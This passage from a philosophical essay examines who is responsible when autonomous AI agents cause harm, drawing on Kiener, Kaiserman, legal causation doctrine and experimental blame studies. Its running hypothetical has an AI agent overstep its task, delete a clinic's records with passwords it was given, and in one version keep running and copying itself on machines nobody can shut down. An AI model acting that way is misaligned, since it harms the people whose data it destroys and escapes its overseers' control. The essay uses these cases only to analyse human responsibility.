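It is less clear that a promise can make someone blameworthy. A woman who agrees to pay her brother's debts owes the money, but she doesn't become guilty of murder by offering to serve his sentence for it. Consent seems able to create liability, and perhaps a duty to explain, but not guilt. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that responsibility requires a causal link to the act, or some other link that doesn't depend on an agreement. They reply that we don't have to accept this requirement. But their commander has such a link, because she sends the machines into battle knowing what they might do. If it seems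 fair to blame her, this is probably why, and blaming her would be just as fair if she had refused to sign.

A related proposal is called the "moral gambit". Everyone who knowingly takes part in designing, developing or using an autonomous weapon accepts responsibility for what it does, including what nobody could predict, and hopes that nothing goes wrong. Nobody can impose this responsibility on them or attach it to their rank, and they must know enough about the system to understand the risk. The gambit isn't permissible for lethal weapons, because they would be risking other people's lives. That restriction is sensible, but it raises the awkward question of whether the gambit would be permissible in the server case, where the firm risked other people's medical records.

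Any voluntary scheme also has trouble with careless firms, because only scrupulous ones will accept responsibility. We can say that a firm that won't accept responsibility shouldn't deploy the agent, but if it does so anyway, we need some other ground for holding it responsible. That ground would apply to the scrupulous firms too, whether or not they had promised anything.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener considers whether people can take on responsibility at will. He and David Enoch have both argued that people can make themselves responsible for something simply by declaring that they are. He thinks the strongest objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. His newer answer is that when an AI does harm, many people are already responsible in one sense, but it would be arbitrary for the victims to single out one of them. Someone who steps forward gives the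 victims permission to hold her in particular to account. This makes the power to take on responsibility much more plausible, provided that people really are responsible before they declare anything.

### The lorry driver

Kiener's argument that humans remain answerable after losing control begins with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe the special regret people feel about harm they have caused rather than only witnessed. Kiener uses it to ask what the driver owes the child's family.

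He thinks the driver has to answer for the death, and proposes a condition that is enough to make anyone answerable for a harm:

- **Causation:** the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- **Obligation:** the person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

The driver meets both, since he hit the child and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. Neither requires fault, which is why Kiener calls this *strict* answerability. The child's parents are entitled to ask the driver what happened, what he did to avoid it and whether he took proper care. His answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and it wasn't enough. He owes them an answer even if they already know he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

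Kiener bases the driver's duty to answer to the family on a claim by John Gardner. Gardner held that when we fail to do what a reason requires, even justifiably, the reason doesn't disappear but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If we had a reason to take the children to the beach today and didn't, we now have a reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise. Kiener thinks that answering to the family is a central part of the next best thing for the driver. If the driver called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, he would show the family disrespect and hurt them again.

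Gardner's point is hard to apply here because it concerns reasons we have failed to satisfy, and the driver did everything his obligation demanded. If his only reason was to drive carefully, he satisfied it. Kiener replies that the driver fell short in another way, since his precautions were meant to keep people safe and a child died. The reply works best if the driver also had a reason not to hit the child, which seems right, since people drive carefully to avoid hurting anyone.

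A sceptic could accept that the driver owes the family something but deny that this is responsibility. Perhaps everyone close to a tragedy owes the bereaved some decency, and the driver was just the closest. A passenger who shrugged and walked off would be callous too. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. It is supported by the fact that the parents can ask the passenger only what she saw, but can ask the driver how fast he was going and whether he had checked his brakes, and expect him to defend what he did.

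David Shoemaker rejects Kiener's conclusion more directly. He argues that people answer for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver's judgement was fine, so the driver has no reason to change how he makes decisions. Shoemaker adds that nobody is answerable without an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver had none when the child ran out. Baum and colleagues explain that Kiener accepts this requirement but says the driver had his opportunity earlier, because checking the brakes and keeping to a safe speed are already ways of responding to the reasons against running people over. Kiener, like defenders of tracing, looks to an earlier time, but his argument doesn't require the driver to have made a bad choice then.

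Strict answerability also differs from strict liability, under which the law can punish people or make them pay however careful they were. Under strict answerability, a driver who shows that he took proper care has given the answer he owed and shown that nobody should blame him.

### Abundance

When software drives the lorry, many people are in a position like the driver's. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer called Carol has designed a vehicle to speed up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, the tyres slip and it crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

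Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer, or there may be reason to question them later than others, but they still have the duty. He excludes people who contributed nothing. If Carol had instead designed a backup system that would have caused the same crash, but Dan's settings caused it first, only Dan would have to answer.

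The obligations vary with people's roles. Testers have to try out unusual conditions, regulators have to keep the rules up to date, users have to stay alert, and executives mustn't let profit override safety. So when an AI does harm, many people will usually have both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility, though it may be hard to sort them out.

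In the server case, the list would include people at the developer and the firm, and probably the engineer on shift. It might also include people at the clinic, who were obliged to protect the records but kept no backup. Including them would be harsh if answerability implied blame, but the patients are surely entitled to ask the clinic why there was no backup.

Baum and colleagues apply this view to AI agents. In their example, the head of a research group controls her agent by setting rules in advance, and learns that it has sent an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She couldn't have foreseen or stopped that particular message, so they think we should ask whether her rules protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she checked the agent's work often enough for the risks involved.

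The author of the manuscript can demand an answer, and she has several kinds available:

- She can justify what happened, by showing that her rules were adequate and the agent acted as it should have.
- She can offer an excuse, by admitting a hole in the rules that nobody could reasonably have expected her to notice.
- She can deny that the agent caused the harm, or show that preventing it was not part of her role.
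- If none of these is true, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise.

She can be blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. She still owes an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent the message. This matters for agents built on language models, because a firm can't avoid answering by saying that it doesn't understand its own system.

Baum and colleagues leave out agents that work for an institution, so their account doesn't directly cover the firm in the server case. Kiener's list of roles suggests extending the account so that the executives, engineers and testers each answer for their own part. The clinic might find this unsatisfying, because it would probably want to know why *the firm* released an agent onto a shared network, and a dozen people each explaining one small decision might never answer that question.

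### Is answering enough?

Sparrow wanted to know whom to try for a war crime, and an officer doesn't answer that question by explaining herself to the dead soldiers' families. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both missing and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a gap, because nobody needs to be. He suggests that once we have a fair and workable way of making people answer for harm done by AI, we may not need blame as well. Blame may still be warranted if their answers show that somebody was at fault.

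This is convincing for accidents. If the lorry driver took every care, it is hard to see what blaming him would add. It is less convincing when a human who did the same thing would be a criminal. The families of the soldiers who tried to surrender might reasonably want more than an honest explanation. Explanations can also take little effort, since the firm could send the same polite letter to every clinic whose records it lost. Kiener's view provides some protection against this, though not for the first clinic, which gets only the letter. After the first deletion the firm knows about the danger, so if it carries on as before it is negligent and open to blame.

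So the claim that humans lose responsibility when they lose control of a system is false if it means that they owe nothing for what the system does afterward. Strict answerability is compatible with the weaker claim that they are sometimes not to blame.

### Luck

Suppose two lorry drivers are equally careful, but a child runs out in front of one of them and is killed. On Kiener's view, only that driver is answerable for a death. This may look unfair, since one attraction of the control condition is that it stops responsibility from depending on luck.

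Baum and colleagues say that the head of the research group is answerable for what her agent does within the scope of her role, however things turn out, and that luck affects only whether she can justify or excuse it. They add that accepting some luck is part of taking on a role. But even if she must always be ready to explain how she runs her agent, she can't owe anyone an explanation of a harm that never happened. Under Kiener's causation condition, then, whether she is answerable for a harm does depend partly on luck.

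This kind of luck seems tolerable, though, because the unlucky driver is no worse a person than the other one, and Kiener doesn't say he is. He owes an explanation because there is now a family to give it to. Facing that family may be terrible for him, but it is not a punishment. The objection has much more force against a view that lets us *blame* the unlucky driver, and it is a good reason not to infer "it was his fault" from "he must answer for it".

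### When the agent is out of reach

Kiener's causation condition is hardest to meet in the out-of-reach version of the server case, where the agent has been running for months on machines nobody can shut down. But he requires only a contribution to the harm. The firm made one, because the clinic would still have its records if the firm had never switched the agent on.

Some theories of causation don't count this as enough. According to one that Kiener discusses, causing something means transferring energy to it. A firm that started a program months ago, on machines it no longer powers, has transferred very little energy to the deletion. But this theory also has trouble explaining how a man who opens a sluice gate causes the flood that drowns a village, since the water supplies the energy. It is more natural to say that he caused the flood because it wouldn't have happened without him, and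 the firm caused the deletion in the same sense.

This test has the opposite problem: it includes too many people. For example, the deletion also wouldn't have happened without the electricity company. The obligation condition is needed to exclude that company, which has no particular obligation to guard against the loss of medical records. A company that unknowingly hosts the agent may not have one either, until it finds out what is running on its machines.

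The firm did have such an obligation when it launched the agent, and it had the chance to take precautions then. If it put the agent on those machines deliberately, it is like a driver who jumps out of a moving lorry and can hardly deny responsibility for the crash. If the agent escaped despite sensible precautions, the firm is much more like Williams's driver, who was careful and unlucky but still has to answer to the family. If the agent belonged to one person who has since died, he may have met both conditions, but he can't answer to anyone, so the clinic would have to turn to the developer.

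The causation condition does not weaken with time either. Even if the agent were still running in twenty years, copying itself and choosing its own tasks, none of this would have happened without the firm. So if the firm's responsibility ends at some point, something other than the causation condition must determine when.

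## Does a responsible machine make humans less responsible?

The firm's responsibility might end because the agent has acquired some of its own. Suppose engineers one day build an agent that meets every condition for moral responsibility, and this agent deletes the clinic's records. Many people would expect the firm to be less responsible than if an ordinary script had deleted them. Words like "shift", "pass" and "transfer" encourage this expectation because they imply that whatever responsibility the machine gains, somebody else must lose.

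### The pie fallacy

In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that one person's responsibility never shrinks merely because others are responsible too. He was rejecting the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, divided like a pie among the people who share it. Alex Kaiserman, who calls this idea the "pie fallacy", has since defended Zimmerman's argument and corrected parts of it. In Kaiserman's view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and how the two are related.

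Other people can still change those facts. If a woman slips a man a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent and he injures someone, he isn't responsible for the injury. But he is excused because he had no control, whether or not she is guilty, and he would have the same excuse if a brain tumour had caused the outburst.

Liability is often a fixed amount divided among those responsible, because most people think total compensation should equal the loss. If the clinic lost $100,000 and the developer has already paid $60,000, the firm owes at most $40,000. But it doesn't follow that the developer's payment made the firm's conduct any better. The word "shift" probably appeals to people partly because they are thinking about who pays.

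Kaiserman thinks responsibility for an outcome has three dimensions:

- **Causal:** how much the person's act contributed to bringing the outcome about.
- **Agential:** how far the act was freely the person's own. A kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch causes the owner's loss but isn't responsible for it.
- **Epistemic:** how well the person could foresee the outcome. A woman who walks her dog on a bright day isn't responsible when lightning kills it.

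The agential and epistemic dimensions are close to the control and knowledge conditions. A machine's involvement can make the firm less responsible only by changing the firm's position on at least one of the three dimensions.

Kaiserman tests the causal dimension with an example about assassins. An assassin who shoots a man dead is fully responsible for the death. If two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the man, Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that each is as responsible as the lone assassin. If responsibility were a pie, adding the second assassin would halve the first one's share.

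Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about a case in which two assassins shoot a victim so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is as responsible as a lone killer, because any shot kills only if other conditions are met. The victim must not be wearing a bulletproof vest, for instance, and the other bullet is another such condition. Kaiserman replies that the other bullet is a cause of the death, whereas the missing vest is only a background condition. Each assassin therefore only partly caused the death, and is less responsible for it than a lone killer would be. This reduction doesn't depend on the other assassin's guilt, and would be the same if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself.

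Kaiserman argues that what counts as background depends largely on what is normal, which can mean statistically usual, working as designed, or permitted by the rules. Clinics normally keep backups, so the missing backup in the server case may count as a cause of the loss alongside the deletion. If so, the firm contributed to the loss but did not cause all of it. The same would be true if a power surge had destroyed the backup the day before, through no fault of anyone at the clinic.

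### Three bombs

Kaiserman's most useful examples for AI involve a man who plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse. In the first version, the fuse burns down and the bomb kills the enemy. In the second, the fuse goes out, but a passer-by who also hates the enemy relights it. In the third, the fuse goes out and lightning relights it.

The planter seems less responsible for the death when the passer-by or lightning relights the fuse than when it simply burns down. Lightning can't take over anybody's responsibility, so another agent's guilt can't explain why the planter seems less responsible in both cases.

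Zimmerman suggested that the acts of other people are often hard to foresee and control. That doesn't explain these cases, because the planter could foresee the death equally well in all three. He couldn't foresee *how* the bomb would go off, but this hardly matters. Someone who shoots a man with a gun that secretly works by electricity is no less responsible for being wrong about the mechanism. Kaiserman's explanation is causal. When the fuse burned down, lighting it was enough, in the circumstances, to kill the enemy. When it fizzled out, lighting it was not enough, and something else had to happen as well. (The planter is just as wicked in every version. Only his responsibility for the death varies.)

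We can test whether an AI agent's departure from its task makes the firm less responsible by replacing the agent with something nobody thinks is responsible, such as a buggy script, and keeping everything else the same, including what the firm knew. If the firm would be fully responsible for what the script did, learning that the agent is a moral agent gives us no reason to hold the firm less responsible. If the agent behaved so strangely that the firm is less responsible, the firm's responsibility would have been reduced just as much if an electrical fault had made the script behave the same way.

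The server case differs from the relit fuse because the agent was still pursuing the goal the firm had given it, using passwords the firm had given it, when it reached the clinic. The case would be more like the relit fuse if the firm had shut the agent down and an intruder had restarted it months later, or if the agent had finished its work, formed a new goal of its own and set out to sabotage the clinic.

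Many real cases fall between these, and the answer then depends on what is normal for an AI agent. If agents of this kind often interpret their tasks too broadly, a deletion like this one is statistically normal, and switching the agent on was enough to cause it. But the deletion is also a malfunction, and in that sense abnormal. Kaiserman doesn't say which sense should apply. The statistical one seems more relevant to the firm, because otherwise the firm could excuse itself by pointing to the malfunction, however common such malfunctions are.

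### Free, deliberate and informed acts

An influential legal tradition treats intervening agents very differently from natural events such as lightning. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves an earlier person of responsibility for the result, unless the two were acting together. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, an addict injected himself with a drug the defendant had supplied, and died. The House of Lords held that the defendant had not caused the death, because the addict's decision was voluntary and informed.

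*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) traces this rule to the philosophical view that an act governed by one person's will can't also be another person's doing. Sparrow's principle about autonomous weapons depends on much the same view. If that view is right, a machine that was truly responsible for its acts would relieve its operators of responsibility, at least for harm they neither intended nor helped it to do.

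The courts don't apply the rule consistently. When a criminal holds a hostage in front of him and a police officer shoots the hostage by mistake, they hold the criminal responsible for the death. Yet they may also find the officer's shot voluntary, and careless enough to make the officer liable for negligence. So two people can evidently be responsible for one death even when the second acted freely.

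In another case, *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her former lover as he slept, leaving him in constant pain. He eventually asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal, and doctors gave him a lethal injection. Both his request and the injection were calm and deliberate. The trial judge ruled that there was no case to answer for murder, but the Court of Appeal sent the murder charge to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

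*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers an approach suggested by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. On his view, the more predictable someone's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation between an earlier person's act and the harm, whether or not the behaviour is voluntary. The connection is also stronger when the earlier person put more pressure on the later one. If only extreme suffering could have made a man ask to die, the person who made him suffer is largely responsible for his decision. Intending the result also strengthens the connection, so a user who tells an agent to rob a bank can't escape responsibility because it chose a surprising method.

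Even Hart and Honoré's rule wouldn't help the firm much. The agent deleted the records because it took them for stale copies. A person who made that mistake would not have made an informed decision, so the deletion would not break the causal chain even if the agent were as free as any adult. Feinberg's approach leads to the same conclusion, because an agent with a standing goal of freeing up disk space can readily be expected to delete things. The firm would have a better argument if the agent had understood exactly what the records were and sold them to pay for more disks.

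### When humans steer the machine

Conversely, a machine might be less responsible for what it does because humans steered it. Kaiserman discusses this using three versions of a case in which a runaway trolley is heading towards ten people. In the first, a bystander switches it to another track, where it kills one person. In the second, a villain who wants that one person dead has sent the trolley towards the ten, knowing that the bystander will switch it. In the third, she has hypnotised the bystander and makes him throw the switch, though he would have done it anyway.

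Kaiserman concludes that the bystander is responsible for the death whether the villain set up the choice or the trolley ran away by accident, because he responds to the same reasons in the same way. Some philosophers say that responsibility shifts from him to the villain when she only sets up the choice, but in the accident there is no villain for it to shift to. The bystander isn't to blame for the death, and may even deserve praise, because he saved ten people. Under hypnosis he isn't responsible at all, because he isn't responding to any reason.

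Suppose the agent in the server case can respond to moral reasons. If the engineer tells it that the disks are nearly full, she gives it a reason to delete files, and it remains as responsible for its choice as the bystander. If she lies to it about whose files they are, it has the excuse of ignorance. If the developer has altered the agent so that it will delete whatever it finds, regardless of any reasons not to, it is like the hypnotised bystander.

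Training usually seems to fall between giving a model reasons and hypnotizing it. Kaiserman describes a bystander who throws the switch because of moral reasons and hypnosis together, when neither would have been enough alone. The bystander is partly sensitive to reasons, and so partly responsible. The models that Libert and colleagues tested may be similar, since their choices often changed with the stakes but also with the wording.

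In these mixed cases, responsibility does seem to shift from the agent to the developer. The more the developer's training contributed to the deletion, the less the agent was responding to reasons, so the developer's responsibility rises on the causal dimension as the agent's falls on the agential dimension. But there is still no fixed total of responsibility to divide between them. The villain who only sets up the choice is fully responsible for the death without making the bystander any less responsible. And if the training bypassed the agent's judgement and the developer had no way of knowing this, neither may be responsible.

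### Measuring responsibility

A numerical measure of responsibility makes the disagreement about shared causes more precise. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to what happened that would make the outcome depend on that person. Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote was decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

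To apply this to the server case, we can suppose that the developer and the firm each left out a safeguard. The developer could have made the agent refuse to delete any file without a backup, and the firm could have blocked the agent from other organisations' networks. Either safeguard would have saved the clinic's records. The loss therefore depends on each omission as things stand, so N is 0 and both companies score 1.

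Suppose instead that the records were safe only if both safeguards were in place. The developer could have made the agent ask before deleting unfamiliar files, and the firm could have kept an engineer on duty to answer. The agent goes ahead if nobody answers, and the engineer can't answer unless the agent asks, so either omission was enough for the loss. If only the developer had added its safeguard, the records would still have been lost. The loss depends on the developer only after one other change, putting an engineer on duty, so N is 1 and the developer scores 1/2. By the same reasoning, the firm also scores 1/2.

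| What would have saved the records | Score for each company | Kaiserman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Either safeguard alone | 1 | Partly responsible, like the assassins of the hardy victim |
| Only both safeguards together | 1/2 | Fully responsible, like assassins whose bullets were each fatal |

The rankings are opposite because Chockler and Halpern measure how close the outcome came to depending on a person, while Kaiserman measures how much the person's act contributed to causing it. When either safeguard would have saved the records, the loss required both omissions, so each contributed only partly. When both safeguards were needed to save them, either omission could have caused the whole loss by itself.

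Both approaches have awkward results. Suppose ten companies each leave out a safeguard, and the records would have been safe only with all ten in place. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each company a responsibility score of 1/10, so a company could lower its score by working with careless partners. Kaiserman's view avoids this, but it implies that a company that could have prevented the loss by itself is less responsible than one that could not have prevented it without help. The fact that a loss would have happened anyway is often a poor excuse, but it is odd for that fact to make a company more responsible.

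Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy, because they think responsibility is more "diffuse" after a lopsided vote. This is only partly fair, because Chockler and Halpern's scores don't divide up a fixed total. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election score six points in total. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the other causes are responsible agents. The developer would still score 1/2 if the firm had put an engineer on duty and a power cut had switched off her screen. So although the two approaches disagree about shared causes, neither implies that a machine lowers a human's responsibility by being responsible itself.

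Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of *blame*, which is the responsibility score a person should expect given what she believed, or ought to have believed, before acting. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman who fired it scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0. But if each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

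This can reverse the order of the two server examples. Suppose the firm left out its own safeguard while thinking it 80% likely that the developer had built the other one. If either safeguard was enough, the firm expected its omission to be harmless with a probability of 0.8 and decisive with a probability of 0.2:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

If both safeguards were necessary, the firm's omission would be decisive when the developer had done its part, and one of two sufficient causes when it had not:

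0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9

The firm is much more to blame when it knows that the developer's safeguard is useless without its own, which seems right. If the firm should have checked and would have found that the developer had built no safeguard, its degree of blame rises to 1 in the first example and falls to 1/2 in the second. The fall seems wrong, because knowing that the developer has been careless doesn't give the firm a better excuse for being careless too.

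Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though moral judgement needs both. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, as Kaiserman also does.

Other measures do fix the total. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. In its example, player 3 can bring about the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. Chockler and Halpern's approach gives all three players 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value is 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others, which adds up to 1. If we add an AI agent as a player, the humans' shares may well fall, but only because we chose a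 method that divides a fixed amount.

### Do people blame humans less when a machine has more autonomy?

Whatever philosophers conclude, ordinary people might think that the more responsible a machine is, the less responsible humans are. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully. The main experiment had three versions, with 52 to 56 people reading each. In the first, the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In the second, he only asked it to make money quickly. In the third, he just mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI decided by itself to acquire money. Later experiments, with about 80 people per version, changed details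 of the second story.

| Version | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| User asks for money and leaves the AI unsupervised, developer skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 |
| User asks for money, AI consists of a language model and a separate tool | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

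Blame for the user was 37 points (1.36 standard deviations) lower when he only asked for money than when he ordered the hacking. That is a very large effect, but the AI's autonomy may not explain it, because only the user who ordered the hacking intended a crime. When the AI became even more autonomous by choosing its own goal as well, blame for the user hardly changed (0.01 standard deviations). It is also strange that he was given 49 points of blame for telling a chatbot about his political plans.

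The last two rows come closest to showing the pie fallacy. When the researchers described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although he had typed the same request. When they added a negligent developer, it fell to 36, although the user had behaved worse by also going shopping and leaving the AI unsupervised. These comparisons are weaker than comparisons within one experiment because the groups were recruited for different experiments, but it is hard to think of a good reason for either drop.

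People blamed the AI less than they blamed a human in the same position. In another experiment, they gave 87 points of blame to a human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders, and 47 to an AI that did so on a human's orders. But no version had two humans, so we can't tell whether the user would have got less blame if he had asked a human assistant for money and the assistant had chosen to steal it.

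Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, compared AI and human partners in four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. In each study's story, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake with customers' loans, with no indication of which member had caused it. Participants held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. The effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, and it appeared even when participants imagined being the human. In the second study, participants who thought the AI had less autonomy than its human partner gave the human more responsibility, which accounted for part of the effect.

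Participants answered by moving a slider between the two team members, so any responsibility they took from one automatically went to the other. They could not say that both were fully responsible. The finding that people hold the human more responsible when the partner is less autonomous therefore gives little support to the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided.

Rating the human and the AI on separate scales can avoid this problem, but not the others. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 people one of three stories about a legal decision that went wrong because mitigating information was given too little weight. In the first, the AI only organised documents; in the second, it made a recommendation that a human could revise; in the third, it did most of the analysis while the human checked for obvious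 procedural errors. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 across the three stories, and ratings of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. Which story people read accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings of the human and 72% in ratings of the AI.

The reviewer's loss of control could explain this apparent shift. The reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to intervene in each successive story, and anyone who accepts the control condition would rate the reviewer as less responsible for that reason alone. An experiment would have to hold human control constant to find out whether the AI's autonomy matters in itself.

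*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) varied the human's control more directly, though not the AI's autonomy. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, an AI left them one, two, four or six possible actions, and in the last one every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two or more, but having six instead of two made no significant difference. The number of actions also didn't significantly change how responsible they held the developer, the only other human they rated.

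Such experiments are good evidence of how staff, juries and the public will react. They may also help philosophers work out which features the ordinary idea of responsibility depends on. People seem to care about intention, knowledge and control. But the experiments can't establish who is responsible. The user who asked for money did not become less responsible when someone described the AI as having two parts. *Rethinking personhood and agency* separates what people attribute to AI from what they should attribute to it, and warns that people may excuse themselves too easily by saying that the system decided.

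A high blame rating for an AI doesn't show that people think it is a moral agent either. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving AI, including one in which an AI deleted a company's data. About 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault. Those who did were hardly more likely to think that the AI systems they used could plan or feel.

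The shares of fault that jurors assigned had to add up to 100%, as they usually do in real negligence cases. Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Many of these jurors had scaled up everyone's shares in proportion, but in about 27% of the verdicts the victim or the user got more than a proportional increase would have given them. One juror had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%.

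This could cost the clinic money if a jury thought it partly at fault for having no backup. Many American courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If the jury put the clinic's share at 25% instead of 10%, the clinic would receive $15,000 less for a $100,000 loss, even though the firm and its agent had done the same things in both cases.

Courts already have a way to prevent this when the agent is human. An employer is generally liable for an employee's share of the fault as well as its own. In the Pennsylvania case of *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer above the 60% threshold at which a single defendant can be liable for all of the damages. If courts treated the firm's agent like an employee, a jury could assign any share of the fault to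 the agent without reducing what the firm owed the clinic.

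## No one responsible, or no one who can be identified?

"No one is responsible" and "we can't find out who is responsible" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. People can easily mistake the second for the first when an AI agent does harm, because the victims may not know whom to sue, and a jury can divide fault only among people and companies that somebody has brought to court.

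Suppose the agent in the server case reached the clinic because somebody at the firm broke the rules and gave it a password for the shared network. The log that recorded who did this has since been overwritten. Somebody is responsible, but the clinic will never find out who. Now suppose instead that the log is complete, and the clinic learns from it that everyone at the developer and the firm took every sensible precaution, and that the agent got through because of a flaw no test could have found. In that case there may be nobody to blame, even though the clinic knows everything that happened.

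*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares being unable to identify the person responsible for a harm to stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. The chapter calls this an epistemic problem and reserves the term "responsibility gap" for the ontological problem, where no responsible person exists.

Evidence that the responsible party can't be identified is easy to mistake for evidence that no one is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of deployed AI agents, found that under current designs responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". It leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the harm or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible, so the problem is that there are several candidates and no way to choose between them, rather than no candidates.

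### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which arises when many people contribute to a harm and it is unclear how to divide responsibility among them. A standard example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the ferry's doors open, nobody checked them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the problem in this case as purely epistemic, because several people were responsible but it is very hard to know for what and to what extent.

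The difficulty of identifying who is responsible seems to be only part of the problem. Even a perfect inquiry might find only a dozen small failures by different people, none of which seems to deserve blame on the scale of almost two hundred deaths. But it would still be wrong to say that no one was responsible, since each of these people is to blame for something.

Using AI agents adds more contributors to a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that in a human organisation the chain of command determines who has ultimate responsibility. In a team of AI agents, the agent that assigns tasks may have little access to the others' reasoning, and the agent that acts may have little information about the purpose of its task. An investigator then has to trace a decision through several programs as well as through the people who designed and ran them. Kiener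 concludes from the same long list of contributors that responsibility is abundant rather than missing.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four problems with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody it would be fair to blame | AI makes outcomes harder to predict and control, which gives people new and legitimate excuses | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
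| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to each other | Opaque software, trade secrecy and long chains of decisions | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis she made with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | Discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies | A contractor that can't or won't say why its system made mistakes with welfare benefits |
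| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | Lack of awareness, training or motivation | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on people's privacy is not her concern |

Some of these causes are old. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn. Automated driving makes the problem worse by involving more people and organizations. A single crash may involve the driver, the car's manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

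Only the culpability gap means that nobody is to blame. In the other three cases, somebody usually has a duty but can't or doesn't fulfil it. The doctor still owes her patient an explanation even though she can't give a good one. The manager who ignores her product's dangers is failing in her duty, so she is probably to blame if harm follows. A gap in active responsibility before the harm therefore makes a culpability gap afterwards less likely.

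Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can often escape blame legitimately, they will have less reason to make systems safe. That is a good reason to prevent culpability gaps, but it isn't evidence of how common they are.

### Is there a gap at all?

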